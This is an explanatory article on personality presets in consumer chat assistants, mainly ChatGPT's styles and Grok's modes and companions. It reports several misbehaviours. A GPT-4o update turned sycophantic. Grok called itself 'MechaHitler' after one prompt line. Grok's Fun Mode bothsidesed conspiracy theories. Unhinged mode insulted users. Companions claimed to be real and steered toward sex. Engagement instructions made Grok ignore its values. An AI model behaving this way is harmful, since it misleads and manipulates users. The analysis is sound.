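# Selectable personality presets in consumer chat assistants

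## What a personality preset is and how one is built

Consumer chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and Meta AI answer messages using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Each assistant has a default manner, and several let the user choose another. ChatGPT users can ask for replies in a friendly, professional or cynical style. Grok users can talk to a romantic anime character, and Meta has offered AI characters, some based on celebrities.

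OpenAI added its first menu of personality presets in August 2025, with GPT-5. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) listed the four options as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and reported that OpenAI attributed them to better "steerability", meaning how readily a model changes its behaviour when instructed.

A personality preset is a personality that the developer writes and the user picks from a menu. It stays in force until the user changes it. In ChatGPT, a new choice applies to every chat, including old ones. On its help page for the feature, OpenAI defines a personality as "the style and tone ChatGPT uses when responding to you" and adds that it combines "traits, voice, and behavior". Behaviour is considerably broader than tone, and much of the disagreement about presets is about how much broader it is.

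### Settings that resemble presets

Choosing a preset is easy to confuse with choosing a model. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are separately trained models that can answer differently under identical settings. A user who switches from Friendly to Cynical is still using the same model.

Users write custom instructions themselves, unlike presets. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the text can be up to 1,500 characters long on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, and ChatGPT applies it to all chats. A user could describe a sarcastic character there and get something close to the Cynical preset. That user would know exactly what the instructions contain, whereas someone who picks Cynical from the menu sees only a label and a short description.

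Saved memories are details that ChatGPT keeps about a user and draws on later. They can act like a personality even though they aren't written as one. OpenAI warns that a remembered preference for serious, professional replies may override the chosen style or tone it down. Characteristic controls are narrower than presets, because each adjusts one trait while a preset combines several chosen by the company. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. The user can turn each up or down on top of the preset. Turning warmth down is supposed to make the tone more neutral without changing the answer's length or completeness.

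User-made bots are harder to classify as presets. ChatGPT lets people build their own versions of the assistant, called GPTs, which OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) lists separately from custom instructions and memory. For someone who opens a stranger's GPT, the personality is as ready-made as the Friendly preset. But OpenAI did not write it, so we can learn little from it about what the company thinks a personality should be allowed to change.

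### Three hard cases

Many people preferred GPT-4o to its successors because of its manner. OpenAI withdrew the model when it released GPT-5, brought it back after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In its retirement announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some paying users liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", but said only 0.1% of users used it each day. It directed those who would miss the model to the Friendly style and the warmth and enthusiasm controls.

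These users had picked a model from a menu for its personality, and it stayed until they changed it, but a model is not a preset. Its manner comes largely from its training, and a style applied to a different model can only approximate it. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them blamed the difference partly on guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. The Friendly preset may bring back the warm phrasing, but no style setting removes those guardrails.

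The underlying model can also change while the preset keeps its name. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The assistant's manner may therefore shift even if the user hasn't changed the preset.

A reasonable way to tell whether a voice option is a personality preset is to read the transcript. If an assistant speaks in a famous actor's voice but uses the same words the default assistant would have produced, the user has changed only the sound, and the voice is not a preset. It is a preset if the developer has also written the actor's jokes or life story into the instructions.

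The test has two weaknesses. OpenAI's June 2025 voice upgrade made the delivery of emotions, including sarcasm, more expressive, and a sentence read sarcastically can mean the opposite of what the transcript shows. ChatGPT Voice also runs on a different model from the text version of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so someone who speaks instead of typing may get different wording for reasons unrelated to the voice or the preset.

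A children's mode is hard to classify because it changes how the assistant talks and often what it will talk about. The classification depends on who can switch the mode off. Under OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, the assistant should refuse requests such as sexualised or violent immersive roleplay and help with hiding harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places these principles among the hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, and OpenAI uses age prediction to identify users under 18 in most markets. Teenagers do not choose this treatment and cannot switch to another, so it is an account rule. A bedtime storyteller that any user can select and leave would be a preset, even if the company had written it for children.

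### From the menu to the model

When a user picks a preset, the product adds the developer's prewritten text for that preset to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see. OpenAI confirmed this for at least one ChatGPT style in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which prints much of the system prompt behind the now-retired Nerdy personality.

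It is easier to see how a preset is assembled in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, because the code of its command-line version is public. Codex is a tool for programmers, so it only illustrates what a consumer product might do. sugarforever's *Prompt Engineering*, a third-party walkthrough of that code, describes an instruction template with a slot for the personality, which the program fills with Friendly, Pragmatic or nothing. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Personality System* that Codex hides the personality menu when the current model does not support personality instructions. A preset therefore needs both a suitable text and a model that responds to such texts.

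The model receives the system prompt, any custom instructions and memories, and the user's message as one long input, and continues it a piece at a time. There is no separate personality module. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). In practice, a line in a prompt makes some replies more likely, and the developer has to test which ones.

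Prompts work as well as they do because developers train models to follow them. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written framework for that training, ranks OpenAI's fundamental rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. OpenAI wants a hint from the context to be enough to change a model's tone, but only an explicit instruction should override truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec.

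Other safeguards sit outside the prompt. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement as product layers separate from the model, and in October 2025 it described a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model it considers better suited to them. Rewriting a preset would not remove these layers, though it could change how often the model produces output that they need to catch.

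### Why a prompt is easier to undo than training

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what it writes in response to a given input. A system prompt is part of that input. It doesn't change the weights, so it affects only the conversations that contain it. Developers can put the same prompt at the start of every conversation, but it affects them only while it is there.

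Training changes a model's weights, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It then fine-tunes the model on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, to make similar answers more likely. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt and OpenAI rates them, then updates the weights to make responses like the high-rated ones more likely and responses like the low-rated ones less likely.

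The ratings come from reward signals, which score answers on particular qualities, such as whether they are correct, safe or liked by users. OpenAI combines many such scores, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

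The repair involved both mechanisms. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. This was possible because OpenAI still had the earlier version, but a habit that has developed over several generations of models is harder to remove.

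xAI had a similar experience with a prompt alone. In July 2025 it added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims so long as they were well substantiated. Grok went on to post toxic content and call itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted the line within days. This was the standard Grok prompt and no preset, but a preset is made of the same material, and one sentence of it was apparently enough to change far more than tone.

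Some presets combine a prompt with training. For Nerdy, OpenAI wrote a prompt and also rewarded the style during training, so building one preset changed the weights that all ChatGPT users shared.

### What developers write into a personality

OpenAI describes the effects of personality more broadly to developers than to consumers. On its consumer help page, it writes that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". In *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for people who build their own assistants on its models, OpenAI compares personality instructions with ChatGPT's presets and writes that the instructions help control "verbosity, structure, and decision-making style". It also cautions developers against treating personality as "aesthetic polish".

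The guide's four sample prompts support the wider description. The Efficient prompt sets a style by requiring concise answers, but it also forbids opinions and any feature the user has not requested. The Fact-Based prompt instructs the model not to agree with claims that conflict with evidence, to state its assumptions or ask when a question is unclear, and to cite sources if it searches the web. Following those instructions will sometimes change the assistant's answer as well as its tone.

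The samples also help explain what limits a preset. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that the chosen personality will not carry over into an email or code they ask for. Three of the four sample prompts contain a sentence to that effect, and the Professional one calls for business English "unless explicitly directed otherwise by the user". At least in these samples, the limits are written into the same prompt as the personality, so they work only as well as the model follows instructions.

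The guide gives little evidence of what such prompts achieve. OpenAI shows one output for each of the four personalities, each on a different task: a travel-expense announcement, a shopping list for tomato soup, the number of US federal holidays in 2026, and the weather in San Francisco. Because the tasks differ, a reader cannot tell what the personality contributed. The Fact-Based assistant, for example, gave a sourced answer of 11 holidays, but it had a web search tool switched on. The prompts are also samples for developers to adapt. Two of them share a name and nearly all of their one-line description with ChatGPT styles, which suggests they are related but doesn't prove that ChatGPT uses the same wording.

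OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes the text of the Friendly personality that OpenAI shipped in Codex, where the configuration file labels the setting "Communication style". The text begins by telling the model to value team morale as much as code quality, then names empathy, collaboration and ownership as core values. If the model suspects that the user is wrong, it should stay supportive and explain its concerns "while noting valid points". It should raise hidden risks gently, as a shared responsibility and never as correction. The text doesn't tell the model to conceal errors, but it influences how plainly the model describes them, which could affect what a programmer does next when making a risky change to a codebase.

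### Three kinds of preset

It makes sense to sort presets by what their text mainly sets, since even a friendly tone can come with instructions about judgement. ChatGPT's base styles, named after the menu label "Base style and tone", mainly set a way of writing. Other presets change which content the assistant may produce, or push it towards content it would otherwise avoid. Others give the assistant an identity, with a name, a backstory, a face or a voice. A preset with an identity is a persona, and a persona built for an ongoing personal or romantic relationship, like Grok's Ani, is a companion.

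Different kinds of preset call for different tests. A writing-style preset should be tested for whether the substance of the answers stays the same, because the developer has said it will. A content preset is meant to change the substance, and the argument is over whether it should. A preset that gives the assistant an identity also requires checking what users come to believe about the character or feel for it.

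One product can offer all of these, and a single preset can mix them. Grok's website exposed the prompts for a range of personas, including Ani, a doctor, a therapist and a "crazy conspiracist", according to 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas*. The conspiracist's prompt combines a manner of speaking (an "ELEVATED and WILD voice"), a character who spends a lot of time on the message board 4chan, and conspiracy theories about anything and everything.

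## What ChatGPT's preset styles change

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's menu of presets several times since August 2025, renaming some of the original four, adding others and withdrawing one. It has also adjusted Default, the style users get if they never open the menu. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd with GPT-5, alongside Default |
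| 15 August 2025 | OpenAI makes Default warmer |
| 7 November 2025 | A new choice begins to apply to existing chats as well as new ones |
| 12 November 2025 | With GPT-5.1, the menu grows to Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid, Quirky, Cynical and Nerdy |
| 19 December 2025 | OpenAI adds controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis |
| 22 January 2026 | OpenAI updates the default personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant |
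| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI withdraws Nerdy |

### How four personalities became seven styles

Three of the original presets appear to survive under new names. OpenAI described Listener as "reflecting your thoughts back with calm clarity and light wit" and now uses the same phrase for Friendly. Robot gave direct answers "without extra words", as Efficient does today, though OpenAI no longer calls the style emotionless. Cynical's description is almost identical to Cynic's. OpenAI may still have changed the prompts behind these styles without updating the descriptions.

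OpenAI has changed the Default style at least twice since GPT-5 launched. Some users found the first version of GPT-5 too reserved and professional, so eight days after the launch OpenAI added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but gave no scores in the announcement. In January 2026 it made the default for GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster everyday version of that model, more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. OpenAI titled the entry for this change "Personality System Prompt Update", so the default style also depends at least partly on a prompt.

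Model updates can also change ChatGPT's tone, as two did in 2026 without changing the preset menu. In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". In May, it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model and promised fewer gratuitous emojis.

Since November 2025, changing the preset has affected every chat in the account, including existing ones. Before then, it affected only new chats. A user who wants a formal tone in one chat and a playful one in another now has to ask for one of them in the chat itself.

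OpenAI said it withdrew Nerdy to simplify the options and improve response quality, and it later published an account of unwanted effects from the style's training. It moved Nerdy's users to Default, although Quirky's description ("playful and imaginative") is the closest to the one it had given Nerd ("playful and curious").

The menu appears unchanged since GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's Chat tab on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's release notes mention no change to the presets between 17 March and 30 October. Komando's column *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026), which is not an official source, described the settings page on 20 October as listing Default and the same six other styles.

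The models behind the presets did change. Paying users now get GPT-6 Sol by default in the Chat tab, while Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna. Two people who both pick Friendly may therefore be using different models, which may follow the same instructions differently.

### Styles that mostly promise a way of writing

OpenAI's help page *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* has the fullest descriptions of the styles. Its wording was the same in June and September 2026, before GPT-6 reached the Chat tab. It describes Default in one line, as clear and neutral. For each of the other six styles, it lists what to expect and when the style might be useful.

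The Professional preset comes closest to a pure writing style. OpenAI promises formal, precise phrasing, a clear structure, and the jargon of the field the user asks about. In languages that mark formality in their verbs, ChatGPT should use forms suitable for a workplace. None of this specifies which facts to include or what to recommend, although heavy jargon could make an answer harder for newcomers to follow.

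Quirky adds jokes and offbeat observations. OpenAI says it also explains things through metaphors, stories and thought experiments. The company describes the result as real answers in an imaginative frame, which implies that the humor shouldn't make them less accurate. But a poor metaphor can mislead, because it is part of the explanation. OpenAI also expects occasional surprises that make serious topics "feel lighter", so the model has to identify when a serious topic should stay serious.

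OpenAI describes the Cynical style as sarcastic, teasing and irreverent without being hostile. It says the style still gives direct, practical answers "when it matters", which leaves the model to determine when that is. Someone who asks half-jokingly about a real problem therefore relies on the model to detect that the problem is real.

### Styles that also promise content

OpenAI tells users to expect three things from the Friendly style: answers that point out trade-offs and likely outcomes, an occasional clarifying question or two, and guidance that helps users make their own decisions. None of these is about tone, although the style's name suggests a tone setting. OpenAI mentions warmth and light wit only in the one-line summary above the list. It recommends the style for planning, personal reflection and decision support, where a question about the user's circumstances could change the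 advice.

The Candid style is meant to give clear warnings about risks, gaps and trade-offs, along with constructive suggestions and encouragement, so it isn't simply the blunt option. OpenAI recommends it for checking plans, drafts or decisions. A reply that points out a serious risk differs in substance from one that doesn't, even if their tone is similar.

The Efficient style puts the answer first and follows it with brief reasoning or steps. Where it helps, the style should break a problem into inputs, levers the user can change, and outputs. OpenAI also promises occasional citations for factual claims. These help the reader check an answer, but brevity makes checking harder because a shorter answer usually has to leave something out.

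OpenAI's claim that a personality only guides communication is defensible if communication includes choosing what to mention. If "style and tone" covers only how things are said, Friendly, Candid and Efficient change more than style and tone. I expect their effect on what gets mentioned to matter most when someone asks for advice, because what the assistant mentions can determine what the person does.

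OpenAI claims that certain styles should more dependably do what their descriptions promise, but other styles can do those things too. Default can still mention trade-offs, although OpenAI doesn't list them under that style, and a model using Quirky can still warn of a risk. One would need the prompts to know how firmly OpenAI instructs each style, and it has published much of only one, for the retired Nerdy style. Outsiders claim to have extracted prompts for the current styles, but these are unconfirmed.

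### Seven answers about ants

OpenAI illustrates the styles with sample answers to the same requests. All seven answers to whether ants farm fungi amount to yes. The Cynical answer adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks, and the Friendly one compares the mutual dependence of ant and fungus to a "forever marriage". The Default answer opens with "Yep" and calls the ants tiny mushroom farmers, despite the style's neutral description.

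The answers also differ in how much they explain. The Efficient answer describes in four short sentences how the ants gather plant material, grow fungus on it underground and eat what the fungus produces. Both answer the question, but the Professional answer is nearly four times as long and adds that the ants keep the garden healthy by weeding the crop and using antibiotic-producing bacteria to protect it.

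The Candid answer leaves out most of the farming process and instead describes tiny workers that ride on leaves to guard against parasitic mould. The Quirky answer has ants farming while dinosaurs were still around, whereas the Cynical, Friendly and Professional answers give only "millions of years". The most playful answer therefore makes the boldest claim about dates, and a reader might take it as part of the joke or as a fact.

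Most of the promised content features do not appear in these samples. The Efficient response cites no source, which is consistent with a promise of only occasional citations. The Friendly response asks no clarifying question and the Candid response warns of no risk, but there is little reason for either in answering a factual question about ants. The example therefore shows differences in wording much better than it tests the promises that would matter for advice.

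Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, even under identical settings. OpenAI gives one answer per style and doesn't state which model produced it, so a reader can't tell which details came from the style. A fairer comparison would be to ask the question many times under each style and look for differences that persist.

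### Three requests for code

The coding samples are also limited because OpenAI prints only the introductions, not the code. For a simple maze in Pygame, a library for writing games in Python, Efficient has no introduction. Cynical's includes a prediction that the player will eventually wonder why they didn't go outside. Quirky's opens with "Nice, Pygame time" and an emoji, and Professional's just offers a complete example to put in a file and run.

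The samples for a simple table-tennis game follow much the same pattern. Efficient again skips the introduction, Candid gets to the game in one sentence, and Cynical jokes about how much extra software programmers install to move a ball. These differences are easy to attribute to the styles because each description promises the joke or its absence.

The third request, for a space-themed text adventure, is more revealing because the introductions describe somewhat different games. Default's game has optional combat, several endings and a way to save progress. Cynical's also has combat and several endings, but the introduction doesn't mention saving. Friendly's has saving and a small parser, which lets the player type commands as well as choose from options.

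Those are differences in the product, or at least in how the introductions describe it. They could be ordinary variation, since the request leaves almost every design decision open. The style might also influence what the model decides to build. The examples don't favor either explanation, because the code is missing and there is only one sample per style.

### Adjusting one trait at a time

In November 2025, OpenAI said it was experimenting with characteristic controls, including one for conciseness. The four controls it released in December did not include that one, so someone who wants shorter answers has to choose the Efficient preset or write an instruction.

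OpenAI says that turning down enthusiasm, like turning down warmth, should not shorten an answer. It does not say whether turning either setting up will lengthen one. More warmth should make ChatGPT sound kinder and more sincere, while more enthusiasm should add excitement, curiosity and "active interest". Added curiosity will probably bring at least a few more words, and perhaps a question or an extra idea.

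The other two controls affect how responses look. Turning up headers and lists can also add more tables, while the lower setting relies on paragraphs. With emojis turned down, ChatGPT should use them sparingly in casual conversation and leave them out of informational answers. With emojis turned up, it should use only slightly more of them.

OpenAI says that these controls work alongside the base style, but doesn't say which prevails when they conflict. Komando recommends Candid with all four characteristics turned down, so that criticism comes before compliments. But OpenAI also promises encouragement from Candid. A user who follows this advice may keep the warnings and lose some of the encouragement, or the style's own instructions may preserve it.

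Which chats each setting affects is also slightly unclear. OpenAI writes that changing a characteristic affects the current chat and new ones, whereas changing the base style affects every existing chat. If both descriptions are exact, someone who changes both and then reopens an old conversation could get the new style without the new characteristic.

GPT-6 also affects formatting, because it can select text, charts or interactive tools for each answer. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports that the web version has a separate "Layout and visuals" setting, but that some visual elements may appear even when it is off. Asking for fewer headers and lists may therefore not be enough to get plain paragraphs.

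### Where a preset gives way

A style applies more to ChatGPT's own side of the conversation than to the things a user asks it to make. Emails, code, social media posts and résumés should follow the user's instructions and the context, "not necessarily" the selected personality. In OpenAI's example, a user with Friendly selected asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, and should get clear, working code without the style's usual reflective conversation.

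In many replies, the preset style applies to only part of the text. According to OpenAI, Cynical can joke in the introduction to a maze game while the code below it stays plain. Similarly, Komando points out that someone who has selected Friendly still has to ask for a warm email if they want one. OpenAI says only "not necessarily", so some of the style may still reach the finished text.

A saved memory can override or weaken a preset even if the user didn't write it deliberately. In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a memory system that updates automatically and keeps the details ChatGPT treats as most important. If someone mentions while working that they prefer serious replies, Quirky could later become less playful without them changing any setting.

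OpenAI says a personality works "alongside" custom instructions and can gain nuance from them, but it doesn't say which takes priority when they directly conflict. Komando warns that an instruction to be supportive can override or weaken the chosen style. That seems likely, since a specific request from the user is hard to ignore, but it is her interpretation, and OpenAI has not published a ranking.

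Instructions within a conversation can "adjust or obscure" the preset style, so someone using Cynical can ask for a serious answer without changing the setting. That fits the Model Spec, which allows a hint from the context to change the tone, even though it ranks developers' instructions above users'.

OpenAI writes that a memory may reduce the "visible traits" of a personality, but it is less clear about what happens to the content a preset is supposed to provide. If a memory records that the user wants short, serious replies, Friendly's replies might lose their wit but still point out trade-offs, or they might leave out the trade-offs too to save space. The user would get different advice in each case.

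OpenAI announced in November 2025 that changes to custom instructions would apply immediately to all chats, but its help page, *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*, still states that updates are reflected "only in future conversations". That statement answers a question about chat history, so it may only mean that old replies stay as they were. Because the announcement has a date, it is the better guide to how the setting works now.

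When a preset has little effect, the cause may be the user's memories, past chats or custom instructions. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has had a Sources icon below responses that lists the relevant ones, although OpenAI cautions that the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. The user can also try a temporary chat, which by default uses neither memories nor custom instructions. But OpenAI's announcement of the current temporary-chat options doesn't mention the base style, which may not apply there, so a neutral reply would not prove that the style is weak.

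When OpenAI introduced the first four personalities, it also said they would not apply to Voice mode. It has announced several new voice models in its release notes up to 30 October 2026, but has not lifted that restriction there. Someone who has chosen Cynical for text may therefore not hear the same sarcasm when they speak to ChatGPT.

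## What Grok's personality modes change

xAI has promoted Grok's modes largely for what they let the assistant say, including insults, sexual content and conspiracy theories, whereas OpenAI describes most of ChatGPT's styles as ways of phrasing an answer. Even default Grok answers almost any question "with a touch of wit and humor", according to xAI's *Consumer FAQs*, so a mode has to go further than that to be noticeable.

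### Fun mode and regular mode

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 with a warning not to use it if "you hate humor", as Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, reported. Users had two modes to choose from. Grok started in fun mode, which was edgy and opinionated, and users who wanted straighter answers could switch to regular mode. An online encyclopedia article, TroyWiki's *Grok 1*, describes the early chatbot as sometimes aggressive in tone but never aggressive to the user.

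The article also mentions an early comparison by Vice magazine, which asked Grok about debunked conspiracy theories such as Pizzagate, the claim that Democrats ran a child-abuse ring from a pizzeria. Regular mode identified them as false, while fun mode presented both sides.

FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues compared the two modes more systematically in *Just Asking Questions* (2026). In late 2024 they asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, counting Grok-2 Mini and its Fun Mode as separate chatbots. They posed as a casually curious user and asked both neutral questions ("Who killed JFK?") and leading ones ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). They asked 5 to 15 questions per theory, started a new chat for each theory, and used a fresh account for Grok. They then coded every answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the claim with facts. They checked the coding on a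 sample of 63 answers, about a tenth of the total, which implies roughly 90 answers from each chatbot.

Both versions of Grok tended to present conspiracy claims as equal to verified information, which the researchers call "bothsidesing". Fun Mode did this more consistently. It also played down concerns about conspiracist views, mostly avoided taking a position, and sent users to websites that promote the theories. Default Grok was more likely to counter a claim with facts and point to verified sources.

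When asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Grok's Fun Mode replied that there was evidence of smoke, which could mean fire or "someone burning their toast", and that the truth "remains elusive". The mode's humour changed the substance of the answer, because the joke left a false claim open.

Fun Mode still had some limits. It did not present both sides when researchers asked about false claims of Israeli involvement in the 9/11 attacks. We can learn little about the mode from its answers about the Kennedy assassination, because all seven chatbots entertained several theories on that topic.

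The bothsidesing result is also among the more reliable ones. The preprint of *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) reports coder agreement of 0.950 on that feature, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.784 on whether an answer was non-committal. FitzGerald wrote in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that Fun Mode "performed the worst across all dimensions". That overstates the paper's findings, since Google's Gemini, which often declined to answer, did worst at countering claims with facts and directing users to verified sources.

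The researchers asked no follow-up questions, and Grok-2 Mini is now several generations old. xAI removed the Fun Mode switch in December 2024, although users could still turn the mode on by typing "activate fun mode".

### The voices of February 2025

xAI's next set of personalities came with Grok 3's voice feature. Musk had teased an Unhinged Mode for nearly a year, and before it launched, B&T reported that xAI's FAQ promised "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive" responses. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*, the voice feature initially required a paid subscription and worked only in the iOS app.

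All the personalities used the same female voice but differed in what Grok said and how it said it. The descriptions below come from The Decoder's list, TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point*, and Techzine's *Grok curses and screams as uncensored ChatGPT alternative*.

| Personality | What it adds to default Grok |
|---|---|
| Unhinged | Profanity, shouting and insults aimed at the user |
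| Conspiracy | Eager talk of conspiracy theories, Bigfoot and alien abductions |
| Unlicensed Therapist | The role of a psychotherapist |
| Grok Doc | The role of a doctor |
| Sexy (18+) | Explicit sexual role-play, in the manner of a phone sex line |
| Romantic | A hesitant, stuttering manner |
| Storyteller | Stories |
| Meditation | A guided meditation |
| Professor | An academic manner and a focus on science |

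Users could also create their own characters. The last three personalities in the table would fit easily into ChatGPT's menu, but ChatGPT's voice mode did not allow the explicit scenarios that Grok's Sexy personality offered.

Riley Goodside, an AI researcher, posted a recording of Grok's Unhinged mode on 24 February 2025. He kept interrupting Grok to ask it to yell louder. It let out what he called "an inhuman 30-second scream", insulted him and hung up. Grok was at least partly doing what he asked when it screamed, though TechRadar described an AI that became frustrated and finally snapped. In his post, Goodside doesn't mention asking Grok to insult him or hang up.

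One recording isn't enough to show how often Unhinged behaves like this. But the insults seem to have been routine, since The Decoder reported that the mode used vulgar language and humiliated users by default. This is a clear change from the early Grok, which was rude but didn't attack the user. Hanging up changes more than tone, because the user loses access to the assistant until they start another call.

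Techzine reported that in tests, Grok's voice mode often repeated itself and got stuck in loops, as if it were following prepared talking points.

### Playing a doctor or a therapist

Default Grok can discuss symptoms or a bad week without claiming to be a professional. The Grok Doc and Unlicensed Therapist modes discuss them in the role of a doctor or therapist, which may make the same advice seem more authoritative. The name "Unlicensed Therapist" is both a joke and a disclaimer, but users may not take it as a reason to distrust the advice.

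Mintlify's *Grok Personas*, a third-party collection of leaked prompts that xAI has not confirmed, lists six text personas: Companion, Unhinged Comedian, Loyal Friend, Homework Helper, "Not a Doctor" and "Not a Therapist". If the prompts are genuine, xAI told "Not a Doctor" that it was an AI medical adviser "with expertise in all medical fields", and "Not a Therapist" that it was a professional AI therapist offering evidence-based support. Both menu labels would then contradict the roles xAI gave the model.

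Both personas carry a disclaimer that they don't replace a licensed professional. But under most of the six prompts, the model must also treat its instructions as second nature and not repeat their wording. This keeps the character natural, and it could also make the model less likely to remind users of the disclaimer.

Loyal Friend is much closer to a ChatGPT style. Its prompt specifies a warm, slightly sarcastic manner, in lower case with little punctuation. Homework Helper is supposed to give accurate answers and clear explanations, and Unhinged Comedian "unfiltered" takes. Switching between these two modes changes both the humor and how much accuracy the prompt requires.

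### Companions that do more than talk

In mid-2025 xAI added animated companions, including Ani, an anime-style young woman, and Rudi, a red panda. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes Ani in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) as flirtatious, dressed in revealing outfits and inclined to steer conversations towards sex. Good Rudi is meant to be suitable for teenagers, while a second version, Bad Rudi, talks about "a range of objectionable behaviors" and appears only in the adult version of the app.

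The Sexy voice already offered erotic role-play. Companions add a relationship level, which users raise by spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes". Users can also unlock clothing for the companion by keeping up a streak. The app sends notifications inviting them back, sometimes to continue a sexual scenario.

The companion's notifications and scoring lie outside the conversation, so changing its prompt would not remove them. Unlike most presets, a companion can contact users after they have closed the app. Both features encourage more use, and xAI reserves full access to companions for paying users.

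Common Sense Media found that companions became possessive and compared themselves with users' real friends. Some claimed to be real and to think about users while the users were away. When a tester asked a companion to talk "all night", it agreed at once. The testers were using accounts for teenagers, though an adult might enjoy such exchanges as fiction.

### What Grok offers in late 2026

Grok now has a different legal owner. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as Grok's provider. The terms don't list Grok's modes, and it is harder to establish which presets Grok currently offers than which ones ChatGPT does.

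The latest detailed, dated list is from January 2026, when Common Sense Media recorded conspiracy, unhinged, argumentative, romantic, sexy and therapist modes. It also recorded companions, and a story time and a trivia game for children. In April, Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* described personas ranging "from loyal friend to unhinged comedian", which matches two names in the leaked collection.

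xAI's FAQ still told users in June that they could choose personas, and that they could instruct Grok to be "fun" or "unhinged". It compared the first to a funny uncle who juggles at the dinner table and the second to an amateur stand-up comic. Selectable personas therefore survived at least into the middle of 2026. It is less certain that each of the original voices is still on the menu.

### Believing in a cabal and persuading others of it

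When Grok's website exposed its persona prompts in August 2025, the conspiracist persona attracted the most attention. 404 Media reported that its prompt explicitly instructed it to convince users that conspiracy theories, such as "a secret global cabal" running the world, were true. If so, xAI instructed its product to mislead users, and calling the persona a character would be a poor defence.

The passage that 404 Media quotes is milder than that description. It mentions a wild voice and hours spent on 4chan, followed by the line "Most people would call you a lunatic, but you sincerely believe you are correct," and ends with an instruction to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions when appropriate. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* and Social Media Today quote the same lines. The Telegraph's report, reposted as *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot designed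 to be ‘crazy conspiracy theorist’* (2025), describes a persona that believes in the cabal but does not include the claim about convincing users.

Playing a believer is different from trying to convert people. An actor who plays a flat-earther can succeed by making the character vivid, even if nobody in the audience changes their mind about the Earth. A recruiter for a flat-earth society succeeds only if somebody does, and so has reason to find out what the listener already fears, leave out the weak points and try again after a refusal. In a prompt, the sign of a recruiter would be a stated aim about what the user should end up believing.

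In the quoted lines, xAI told Grok to portray a conspiracy theorist. Nearly all of them describe the character's voice, habits and beliefs, and the remark about being a lunatic gives the model a reason to play the role as absurd. Only the last instruction concerns the user, and it is about keeping the user engaged, not getting the user to agree. These lines don't support 404 Media's stronger claim, which would need evidence from another line of the prompt.

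I don't think this makes the prompt harmless. When challenged, a character who sincerely believes a theory will defend it with arguments that a user may find convincing. The passage also doesn't tell the model to step out of the role if the user seems to be taking it seriously, which a human actor would probably notice without being told.

Asking Grok to be engaging can also cause problems, judging by xAI's experience. After Grok's offensive posts on X in July 2025, the company tested the account's instructions to find which lines were responsible. It blamed three, including one to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and concluded that they had steered Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to produce an engaging response (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those instructions were for Grok's public account, not a selectable persona, but the conspiracist persona's prompt,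 exposed a month later, contained a similar request.

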